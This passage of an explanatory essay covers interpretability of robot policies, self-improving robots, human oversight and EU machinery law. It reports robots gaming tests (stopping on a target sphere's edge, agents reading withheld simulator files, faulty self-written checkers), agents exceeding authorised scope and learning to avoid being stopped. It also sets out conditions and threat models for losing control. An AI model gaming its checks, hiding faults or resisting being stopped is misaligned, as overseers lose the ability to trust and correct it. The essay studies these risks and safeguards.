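The models could still ignore their instructions. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. On one set of tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, it succeeded 32% of the time with no instruction, compared with 91% normally. Where the scene left several goals open, removing the instruction cut its success from 93% to 6%. The information was in the network throughout, but the policy relied on it mainly when the picture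 was ambiguous, so an engineer who had only the probe results would have overestimated how closely the robot followed instructions.

Grant and colleagues tested what drives the movements by recording a model's activity during one task and inserting it while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases, while two other models did so in only slightly more than half. On a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, and the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

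Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements to fixed places rather than a concept such as "pick up the block". This fits other tests in which policies failed when objects were moved slightly. But the inserted activity replaced most of what the network had computed about the new scene, so some replaying was to be expected. Without the insertion, the arm reached for the object in its new position. The experiment is better evidence of what the later layers contain than of how the undisturbed policy determines where to reach.

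Another common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a policy's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing that a person can name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that many features, such as those that follow the gripper as it closes on a bowl, keep a single meaning on new attempts. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies some features associated with one type of failure and others associated with success. An engineer could use such features to detect that a grasp is going wrong, although an association alone doesn't show what caused the failure.

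Researchers can't always use a feature they have named to control the model. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases they tested, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. In two models, however, many removals ruined the policy. An apparently accurate description can also leave out something essential. One autoencoder averaged π0.5's activity over each planned movement and scored above 95% on a standard measure of accuracy, but when the policy ran on this averaged version, its success rate dropped from 90% to 3%.

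Tools for interpreting one robot policy may not work on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and traced which layers of two models responded. Both models reacted strongly to changes of direction, but in different layers. A fast approximation of the tracing method agreed closely with the exact method on one model but not on the other. The experiments show where in the model an instruction affects the movement, but not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

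This is a serious limitation for a robot that keeps retraining. A feature that an engineer named in March may mean something else after April's training, and a tracing method that was reliable before may no longer be, so she would have to recheck her tools as well as the robot. Outsiders may not be able to check at all, since these methods generally need access to the weights. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) lists this need for access as a limitation of its own method, which the researchers tested on a single arm.

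### Which change caused the failure?

Even with good tools, a failure can be hard to explain when several things have changed at once. Suppose the arm retrains its policy, recalibrates its camera and rewrites its gripping routine in one night, and its success rate falls from 90% to 80%. By the same calculation as for the earlier mug trials, telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 trials per version. Testing all eight combinations of old and new components would therefore take 1,600 trials, or about 53 robot-hours. With ten changes, there would be 1,024 combinations, and testing them would take nearly 7,000 robot-hours.

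Engineers can do much better than this if the changes act separately, because each trial of a mixed version then gives some information about every change. The difficult cases are changes that interact. For example, the new policy might approach the mug faster, which works with the old firm grip, while the new routine might grip more gently, which works with the old slow approach. A robot using both would drop the mug, even though neither component is faulty by itself.

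Zhou and colleagues warn that blaming the wrong component for a failure can lead a robot to edit one that was working. They also describe systems that move shared steps into a common routine and rewrite older programs to use it. This saves work, but a later edit to the routine could break a program that no one has edited. Some systems keep each change small or record past edits and their results, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

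Like the engineers, the robot's improvement procedure has to identify a fault before it can fix it. Opacity could therefore slow the learning loop as well as hide it from people. Vinge allowed for something similar in the 1998 debate. The future he ranked second most likely had no singularity, because people never learned to manage the complexity of their software.

### When reviewers fall behind

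In most current systems, as Zhou and colleagues note, people still make the final choice of which update to adopt. Whether they can continue to do so depends partly on simple arithmetic. If robots propose *p* changes a day, each takes *h* hours to review, and the reviewers have *R* hours a day between them, then the backlog grows whenever

*p* × *h* > *R*.

Suppose five engineers each spend six hours a day reviewing changes, and each change takes two hours. They can review 15 changes a day. If the robots propose 40, the backlog grows by 25 a day, and after 20 working days 500 changes are waiting, which is almost seven weeks of work. If the team instead let the other 25 through unread and one change in a hundred were harmful, a harmful change would get through about every four days, even if the engineers caught every harmful change they read.

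Physical testing limits the robots too. If every change needed a test as long as the earlier mug comparison, which took 29 robot-hours, testing 15 changes a day would keep 18 arms busy around the clock. The five engineers could keep up with a smaller fleet than that, but a fleet of 96 arms could test about 80 changes a day, far more than they could follow. A much smaller fleet would also make changes far faster than they could follow if it tested them only in simulation, or not at all.

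If AI helped the engineers review each change in 20 minutes instead of two hours, they could review 90 changes a day. But they would then mostly be reading the AI's account of each change, so their understanding of the robots would be only as accurate as that account. If the number of proposals kept doubling, it would also eventually exceed 90 a day.

### Is this opacity new?

In the debate with Vinge, Damien Sullivan argued that companies already produce things too complicated for any one person to fully understand, such as the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel. By that standard, some designs have exceeded individual understanding for decades.

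However, different people understand different parts of an airliner. If a pump fails, the airline can find an engineer who knows why it is shaped that way. No such person exists for a neural network's weights, because nobody chose them.

Testing can partly make up for this. Engineers have long certified complicated machines by how they perform, and the evolved antenna passed its tests in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center although no person had designed its shape. Those tests remained informative in orbit because the antenna had not changed. An arm that updates its policy every night can behave differently each morning, so earlier test results may no longer apply. On one arm, the 29-hour comparison would not finish before the next update.

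Engineers could solve this by freezing each version until they have tested it, though this would slow improvement. Whether they could safely operate a version they don't understand is a separate problem. They could also test the improvement procedure instead of every policy it produces. If they check 50 updates and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the procedure produces harmful updates less than about 6% of the time, as long as conditions stay the same.

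This works only if the procedure also stays the same. In recursive self-improvement the procedure changes, so a good record under the old procedure is weak evidence about the new one. If the procedure changed after every ten updates, a version with a perfect record could still be one that produces a harmful update about one time in four.

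## What would it take for human control to fail?

Engineers who cannot explain what a self-improving arm has learned can still unplug it. For people to lose control as well as understanding, some combination of five conditions would have to hold:

1. The system revises its improvement procedure without anyone's approval.
2. Its changes reach the tests that judge it.
3. It adopts changes faster than people renew the evidence that it is safe.
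4. Stopping it no longer works, or costs too much.
5. It obtains parts, energy and computing without people.

### What counts as losing control?

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety engineering paper, quotes two definitions of loss of control. A European code of practice for AI models refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems are operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A stop button that jams for ten seconds might count as loss of control under the first definition, but not the second.

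*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. An example is a robot arm sweeping a shelf of mugs onto the floor. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A faulty update to household robots might qualify if it injured people in thousands of homes before the maker could withdraw it. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

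*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes two ways people could lose control. In the active form, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing so.

### Changing the procedure without approval

Robot software already makes some changes of this kind in experiments. ENPIRE's coding agents rewrite a real robot's training code without human help, once people have approved the equipment and the tests. In *RoboACE* (2026), one part of the system selects what a robot should practise, and another revises the software that carries out the tasks. Automated optimisers test the revisions and select which to adopt. This raised the success rate on simulated household tasks by up to 35.5 percentage points over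 the initial version. But the underlying AI models did not change, and people had designed the cycle of practice and revision.

In a much longer experiment, described in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents improve a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The agents could write skills and install outside models, while people could repair only the tests, the system's memory and its description of the robot. The robot never completed its task of putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, although the agents invented a useful routine for looking around when it could not see its target, and many of their later changes passed the tests.

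People had to make about two repairs for every skill change the system accepted. This suggests that removing human approval is much easier than removing the need for human help. An agent allowed to repair its own tests would not have had to wait for anyone, but it could have kept a faulty test it was passing.

The main safeguard is to limit what the updating software can change. Luo and colleagues recommend giving it only the files, tools, network access and motor control it needs for the current experiment. A separate service would control the emergency stops, the robot's workspace limits and the safety-critical calibration, and would approve new versions. Every change would carry a record of which model proposed it, what data it used and how it performed, so that engineers could trace a fault. Software agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, so a robot's limits need to be enforced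 by something the agent can't change, not just written in its instructions.

### When changes reach the tests

A robot can spoil a test without changing the test's code. Suppose a program checks the robot's grasp through a camera, and a mug is slipping out of the gripper. If the robot moves the camera so that the slipping is out of view, the program is intact but receives a misleading picture. Write protection prevents the robot from editing the program, but not from moving the camera.

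Wang's kitchen robot exploited a similar weakness. The test of whether it had reached an object accepted any position within a sphere, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. It didn't need access to the test, and had none, because it could learn to exploit the flaw through practice.

The faulty success checker mentioned earlier, which was wrong on 91% of the attempts it passed, comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents learn from robot experience. One agent wrote the checker while practising in simulation without an outside judge. That run did much worse than the two without the checker, but runs with the same set-up often had very different results, so the checker may not fully explain the gap.

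The researchers could discover the problem because SEAR also has an independent evaluator. When an agent finishes, the software freezes its policy, and the evaluator tests it from starting positions the agent has never seen, using grading rules the agent cannot read. The evaluator ignores any success the policy reports. Even so, some agents read the simulator's files and obtained information the designers had meant to withhold, such as the shapes of objects.

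In a physical test, an independent evaluator also needs its own way of observing the result. If the robot and the evaluator share a camera, glare on a mug can cause the same error in both. Glare would not affect a scale under the shelf, but the scale could not detect a chip in the rim.

At present, robots can rarely change their main tests. ENPIRE's agents cannot modify the programs that check success, and only people could change Wang's tests. But a system may also write smaller checks for its own use, and SEAR shows that a faulty one can shape everything the robot learns afterwards.

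### What an acceptance gate can do

Even an accurate test does not help if the system adopts changes that fail it. An acceptance gate is a rule for comparing a proposed version with the current one and choosing which to keep.

In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule for accepting revisions to a simulated robot arm system controlled by a language model. Another copy of the model studied the arm's attempts and proposed one revision per round to the instructions, tools and control rules. Under this "champion-challenger" rule, the revised version replaced the current one only if it succeeded more often on the same cases. In other runs, the system adopted every revision.

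| Attempts per version | Practice tasks, adopting every revision | New tasks, after 30 rounds with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% → 0% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 10% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 15% | 51% |
| 100 | 42% → 38% | 67% |

The original version succeeded in 51% of attempts at the new tasks. With 100 attempts per version, the gate produced a gain of 16 percentage points over that baseline. It rejected 22 of the 30 proposals, so most of the model's suggestions were not clear improvements.

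With five attempts per version, the gated run ended slightly below where it had started. One lucky success raises a version's score by 20 points, so the gate can accept a revision that was lucky rather than better. A gate needs enough trials behind each decision, but on a real arm, testing 30 revisions 100 times each would take 100 robot-hours at two minutes an attempt.

The 16-point gain is also uncertain, because each figure for new tasks comes from 100 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true gain could plausibly be from 3 to 29 points.

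A stricter rule for promoting policies makes it less likely that one is promoted by luck. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that promotes a new policy outright only if its lead is at least one and a half times the margin of error. If two policies each had 100 trials and succeeded about half the time, the required lead would be about 21 percentage points. A smaller lead triggers a further comparison on matched trials. Yu estimates that the stricter rule wrongly promotes a policy about once in 1,000 runs, compared with 5 to 21 times under the original rule.

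But on the one series of policies Yu measured, taking the last version worked better than choosing by test scores. Every method that relied on measurements lost 5.6 to 10 points of success on separate tests. So a gate can prevent bad promotions and still reduce performance, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to loosen it.

### Keeping safety evidence up to date

A better success rate does not show that a robot is safe. If the mug arm learns to move twice as fast, it may drop fewer mugs but hit people harder. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate accepting an update from releasing it. Later rounds of improvement build on an accepted update, but the robot may run it in the physical world only once it is released, under stated conditions and with particular safeguards.

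Engineers can release a version in stages, first in an isolated program, then on a few robots with tight limits on speed and force, and finally across the fleet. Suppose an update causes a dangerous movement once in 5,000 attempts, and each robot arm makes 30 attempts an hour. Ten arms would make 7,200 attempts in a day, enough for about a three-in-four chance of revealing the problem. If the maker sent the update straight to 1,000 arms, it would cause around 144 dangerous movements in the same time.

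If each stage takes a day, an arm that updates every night must either delay its updates or run versions whose safety nobody has checked. Running unchecked versions is already technically easy. In *Learning while Deploying*, the training software regularly sent new policies to 16 working robots. Of the five conditions, this is perhaps the closest to being met, because it requires no new ability, only a decision to release updates without waiting for the checks.

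Yu proposes a software register that automatically expires a policy's old test result when training changes the policy, then lists the policy as not validated until someone tests it again. Yu tested the register's individual functions, but no logged round of improvement had yet used it.

Repeated updates cause a further problem even if every one of them passes a good check. Let *Vₖ* be the event that the robot causes some specified harm in round *k*, and suppose the risk of this is at most *δₖ*. Then over *K* rounds,

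Pr(at least one harm) ≤ *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ_K*.

This is the union bound. It holds whether or not the rounds are independent, provided that each *δₖ* is still valid for the robot as it then is. With a risk of 0.1% per round, the bound is 1% after ten rounds and 10% after a hundred. After 1,000 rounds it reaches 100%, which is no guarantee at all. If the rounds are independent and each carries exactly that risk, the chance of at least one harm is

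1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An arm that updated every night would get there in less than three years.

Testing alone could not establish even the 0.1% risk. Engineers would have to watch about 3,000 nights of practice without harm to be 95% confident that the risk per night was below that, but the policy would have changed after the first night. They need protection that works for every version of the policy, such as a gripper motor too weak to crush a finger.

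### A simple controller behind an opaque one

Engineers can also protect people from a policy they don't understand by limiting when it controls the machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system with three components: a high-performance controller that does the work but has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the machine.

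For the mug arm, the neural network would be the high-performance controller, and the safe controller might only be able to stop the arm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority rather than to make it fully verifiable. One variant, Black-Box Simplex, does not require knowledge of the controller's internals, although *PIER* (2026) notes that it establishes safety only under stated assumptions.

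The assumptions matter because the monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the arm is moving towards a person at speed *v*, the monitor and brakes take *t* seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the arm at a rate *a*. Before it stops, the arm travels

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, stops in 20 centimetres. A monitor that switched to the backup 30 centimetres from a person would act in time. If a new policy moved the arm at 2 metres per second, the stopping distance would be 60 centimetres, and the same monitor would switch too late. The monitor and brakes would be unchanged, but the earlier evidence about them would no longer apply.

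Engineers can set wider margins, but the monitor will then interrupt the robot more often. The backup controller works only from certain states, so the monitor must hand over control before the robot leaves the region where engineers have certified that the backup works. If that region is small, the monitor will interrupt constantly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by calculating the region to suit the circumstances and choosing between several backup controllers. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and also when the main controller was a policy trained by imitation.

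These methods are among the best reasons to think that people can control machines they do not understand. However, a backup protects only against dangers that its monitor can detect. A monitor designed to prevent collisions will not detect a robot packing the wrong medicine or a factory building robots that nobody ordered.

### What a rollback cannot restore

If a bad update gets through all of this, engineers can reload the previous version. An older control policy may not work with the current camera settings, so Luo and colleagues recommend restoring a complete set of compatible components. The engineers must also remove any data that the bad version mislabelled, or the next round of training may reintroduce the mistake.

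None of this repairs physical damage. Suppose the arm crushes a mug during practice, then pushes the pieces out of reach with a new tidying routine. A success checker that misses the damage might store the episode as a useful example. Engineers can restore the files and delete the example, but the mug stays broken, so before the arm tries an update, they have to set limits on force, speed and the number of trials.

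The manufacturing loop makes this worse. A factory can restore an old design file in seconds, but if it has already built 10,000 robots to the faulty design, somebody still has to find and repair them.

### When stopping fails or costs too much

An engineer can easily stop a single laboratory arm by cutting the power. With many robots, a stop command has to reach every machine in time. Cutting the power can also be unsafe. A humanoid may fall on someone, and an arm holding a pan of hot oil may drop it. A safe stop may therefore need working sensors, motors and control software, and an update can break any of them.

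A robot rewarded for finishing tasks may also learn to avoid being stopped, since an interrupted task brings no reward. Luo and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong that this depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common method, rates a movement by the best that could follow it, so an interruption does not count against the movement. Sarsa, another method, rates a movement by what actually followed, so interruptions can bias the rating, but a modification removes this bias. This theoretical result shows that engineers can design learning algorithms to avoid the problem, but it does not guarantee that any particular robot will accept being stopped.

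A more likely difficulty is that the stop button works but nobody is willing to press it. If a warehouse switches off one robot arm, a few parcels arrive late. But a city whose robots ran its water supply, hospitals and food deliveries could not switch them all off for a week. Kaczynski described a similar future.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and supporters. If AI took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to listen to people, and those that kept people in charge at the expense of efficiency would be at a competitive disadvantage. People could lose control even if no machine ever disobeyed an order. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar account, in which people gradually lose control through drift and dependency as they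 drop out of the systems that govern their lives.

People can still control robots that would be expensive to stop. Modern cities can't switch off their electricity for a week, but people still control the grid because engineers can repair, replace and redesign it piece by piece. The danger begins when people can no longer do the same with robots, perhaps because nobody remembers how to do the work without them. Cities could guard against this by keeping some trained workers and spare equipment, and by making sure they can stop one part of a fleet while the rest continues. These precautions cost money, which is why competition matters to the argument.

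### Is dependence on people a brake?

Robots still need people to mine metal, make bearings and keep power stations running. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used this kind of dependence to argue that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction. His team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people.

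Extinction is much more extreme than loss of control, but the last requirement is relevant to both. Published accounts of UBTECH's factory show that robots are nowhere near closure, the ability to make everything they are made of. Of the five conditions, doing without people is the furthest from being met.

How quickly people could stop robots by withholding supplies depends on what they withhold. Cutting off electricity would stop most robots within hours, as soon as their batteries ran out, while cutting off spare parts would take years. If a tenth of the remaining robots wore out each year, about half would still be working after six and a half years.

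One reply to the brake argument is that a machine can need human labour even when humans don't make the decisions. Forethought expects a stage of AI-directed labour before full automation. In that stage, someone fitting a bearing might not know what the finished machine was for. People have always done paid work for purposes they did not choose, so an AI might not need to deceive most of its workers.

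Those workers could still refuse, and governments could order them to stop. This check lasts as long as people do the work, but it is effective only if enough of them notice a problem and act together. Competition makes that harder, because any country or company that stopped would lose business to those that carried on.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published another reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI could take as long as it liked to become independent, because people would probably not regain control once they had lost it. This assumes much of what is in dispute, since an AI that still needed people would have to keep them cooperating until it could do without them, and each year would give them another chance to stop.

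Robots depend on people for mining, power and repairs, which makes it much harder for them to escape human control today. This protection would weaken as robots took over that work. It gives people time to put other safeguards in place, but does not replace them.

### Which conditions have to hold together?

A serious accident can happen without any of the five conditions. A robot arm with a frozen policy and all the human help it needs can still hit someone. Releasing updates faster than engineers check them could cause an accident, as with the arm that doubled its speed. A change that altered the tests and let a dangerous policy pass could also cause one, as could a stop button that failed for a few seconds.

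For a loss of control to last, attempts to stop the system have to keep failing, or people have to remain unwilling to make them. The system must also keep getting parts, energy and computing power, whether from people or without their help. For a robotics singularity, it must also be able to change its improvement procedure without human approval. Otherwise people would still decide how the robots improved, even if they could not remove those already at work.

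Lasting loss of control could happen even with accurate tests and up-to-date safety evidence, because people might understand a system well and be unable to stop it. But good tests might warn them while the system was still easy to stop, so faulty testing makes the other failures more likely to last.

An outcome is less likely if it needs several conditions at once, though not always by as much as it seems. If three conditions were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. If the first had a 10% chance, and each of the others became 50% likely once the earlier ones held, the chance would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high. These numbers are only illustrations, but the conditions probably are linked, because competition rewards companies for skipping approvals, releasing updates early and keeping profitable machines running.

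## What does the law require of machines that change their own behaviour?

Companies can gain a competitive advantage by skipping approvals, but the law can make some approvals compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has rules for machines that change their own behaviour. From 20 January 2027, it replaces an older directive. Its rules are fairly clear for a robot that changes within limits set by its manufacturer, but much less clear for a robot that can change those limits.

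### What counts as self-evolving?

The Regulation refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" without defining it. A robot arm that retrains every night clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers a policy that was trained once in a laboratory and then frozen.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the law covers robots that stopped learning before they were sold, because their behaviour is as unpredictable as that of robots that learn afterwards. This reading would include almost every robot that relies on a neural network for safety. Intertek sells compliance services, so it benefits from a broad reading. The law's wording gives some support to a narrower one, since manufacturers must assess hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" after it reaches the market, and a system that no longer learns does not evolve.

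The European Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' news page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had provisionally published four chapters by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

The Regulation does not apply to some machines, including those specially designed for military use or for temporary research use in laboratories. Experiments like ENPIRE, in which software agents rewrite a real robot's training code, may therefore be exempt if their equipment was built specially for research.

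### Who has to check the machine?

Manufacturers can check for themselves that most machinery complies. Six categories require outside assessment, and two of these concern self-evolving behaviour. One covers separate safety components and the other covers systems embedded in a machine. Both apply only if the machine learning performs a safety function, meaning it helps protect people from a risk.

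A company could let the network that controls how a robot picks up mugs change every night without an outside assessment, because that network does not normally perform a safety function. A network that watches for people and stops the arm does perform one, so it would need an outside assessment if it used self-evolving machine learning, even if it were much simpler. This makes sense as long as the safety system works no matter how badly the mug network behaves.

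In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the outside assessors, called notified bodies, jointly recommend assessing only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine. They also note that a type-examination certificate, which an assessor issues after examining a design, lasts at most five years. A person detector that updated every night would go through about 1,800 versions in that time.

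A manufacturer can instead have an assessor approve its quality system, which includes how it designs and tests its products. This option seems better suited to a machine that keeps changing, because the assessor can examine how the company controls the changes.

The Regulation also affects the manufacturing loop. A company that builds robots for its own use has the same duties as one that sells them, so a robot factory in the EU could not avoid the rules by keeping the robots it makes. It would also have to account for design changes during production. The manufacturer must be a person or an organisation, so a company cannot pass these duties to the robots that build its products.

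### Limits, corrections and records

The European Union sets three special requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

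If a manufacturer defines a robot arm's task as moving mugs between a bench and a shelf, the arm is not allowed to teach itself to open the drawer below, even if it can do so safely. The manufacturer could define the task as "handling kitchen objects", but would then have to assess the risks of handling knives and hot pans as well.

A more general requirement prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes itself, even while learning. It does not specify how likely the hazard has to be. Read literally, it could prohibit almost any learning near people, since a small change in how an arm moves could conceivably hurt someone. When current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the Regulation requires manufacturers to come as close as possible. But it does not specify how many trials would be enough to show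 that an update is safe.

A learned policy must also not interfere with the stop controls. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and any emergency stop the Regulation requires must work in every operating mode. These rules can ensure that the stop controls work, but a company may still be unwilling to use them.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. A robot arm could easily announce that it is about to reach for the blue mug. Giving an accurate reason for the movement would be much harder, because engineers often cannot work that out from the network themselves.

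The machine must keep a log of new safety software versions and related interventions for five years after each upload, longer than it must keep records of individual decisions. An ordinary policy for handling mugs might not count as safety software, so neither retention period would clearly apply to it. The machine must still collect evidence that its software has changed, but this might show only that the policy changed on 3 March, not how the old version behaved. After an accident, investigators might be unable to reproduce what the arm did.

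### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a more general law, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, override its output and stop it safely.

The Act also has a rule for systems that keep learning after they are sold. A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. But changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For instance, a provider might specify that nightly training can adjust a network's weights but not a gripper's maximum force.

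These rules would have applied directly to many robots, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products they cover directly. It also postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, points out that lawmakers meant to reorganise these duties rather than abolish them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation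 applies from January 2027, so robot manufacturers could have to follow it for more than 18 months without the new requirements.

The additions will cover only high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. The human-oversight rules would therefore probably not apply to a robot's mug-handling policy, unless its failure could endanger people.

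The provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include the article on changes determined in advance. The Machinery Regulation has its own, narrower definition of substantial modification. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective equipment that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties.

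Planned learning is therefore exempt under both laws, but the machinery definition does not specify how detailed the plan has to be. By April 2026, the group drafting the Commission's guide had not yet settled how to explain substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described "slow progress" after two meetings.

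### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

Technical standards provide much of the practical detail. They are usually voluntary, but in the EU a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. As EUROGIP notes, no such standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, the Omnibus lets manufacturers use standards written for the AI Act.

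ISO revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and the installation around it. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people and added cybersecurity requirements. But ISO notes in its proposal for a separate standard on balancing robots that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around.

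The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels, and so may fall if they lose power. It would apply only in industrial environments, so it would not cover a humanoid in someone's kitchen. In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft, an early stage in which experts are still reviewing the text. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

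China's industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid-robot standards in late 2025, which presented a framework in early 2026. The framework includes safety and ethics, but it is mainly a plan for standards that still have to be written.

### A fleet that retrains every night

Suppose a warehouse has 100 robot arms that pool their experience and retrain a shared policy every night. The scoring rule, training program and acceptance test never change. A separate controller limits each arm's speed and force and stops it when a person comes too close. The training software cannot alter this controller.

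The Machinery Regulation is fairly clear on this case. The fleet has self-evolving behaviour, so its manufacturer must assess the foreseeable effects of the retraining before selling the fleet. The nightly updates are planned, so they are not substantial modifications. If the learned policy performs no safety function, it does not need an outside assessment, however often it changes.

If the training software also updates the network that detects people, an outside body must assess that network because it performs a safety function. The rule against hazardous changes also applies to planned updates, so an update that made the arms too fast to stop in time would be unlawful even if it came from the approved training program.

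The warehouse might also replace the training program with its own. If this created a new risk that required changes to the safety system, the warehouse would take on the manufacturer's duties. It would have to assess the affected machines again and declare that they complied.

### A fleet that also rewrites its tests

Now suppose the training software can also rewrite the acceptance test, and after a few weeks it has lowered the pass mark from 18 mugs in 20 attempts to 10.

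If the test also protects people, for example by rejecting policies that grip too hard, the software must not weaken it in a way that could create a hazard. The manufacturer must also protect software critical to legal compliance from corruption. The simplest way to comply would be to keep safety tests where the training software cannot change them.

Changing the test could affect safety as well as quality, even if the test measures only how many mugs the arm lifts. The European Union requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to preventing objects from falling out of a machine's grip. A dropped mug may do little harm, but a dropped engine block could kill someone, so the same change to a pass mark could be lawful for one robot and unlawful for another.

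Deciding whether the manufacturer foresaw the change is harder. Suppose the documentation states that the software "may revise its acceptance tests". On a generous reading, every later revision is planned, so none is a substantial modification. A stricter reading requires the manufacturer to have set limits on the revisions, such as a minimum pass mark of 17.

The stricter reading fits better with the duty to assess risks before sale, because no one can assess a test that could contain anything. But the wording does not settle which reading is correct, and courts have had little chance to decide because the main duties do not yet apply.

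The requirements to stay within a defined space, obey a stop command and remain correctable apply however many times the robot rewrites itself, because they do not depend on predicting what it will learn. The risk assessment, however, covers only the changes that the manufacturer could foresee when it sold the machine. If a robot repeatedly improved its own way of learning, the manufacturer could still specify which parts may never change, but probably could not describe in useful detail what the rest would become.

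It is also unclear who legally made an unforeseen rewrite. The duties that follow a substantial modification fall on the "natural or legal person" who carries it out, and a software agent is neither. The responsible party might be the manufacturer that supplied the agent or the warehouse that let it run, depending on who controlled the updates.

Either company would also have to notice the change. If the new test hides that the arms have become more dangerous, neither company may realise that the arms need a new assessment. The law can require the companies to keep an independent check on the robots, but the companies would still have to detect the danger themselves.

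## When do forecasters expect it, and what do doubters say?

The best-known forecasts of a singularity are about intelligence in general, with little about robots. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, a group of forecasters predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports on his blog.

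Even if one of these dates is right for software, robots might follow within a year or only after several decades, depending on robot hands, data and factories.

### Dates for robots

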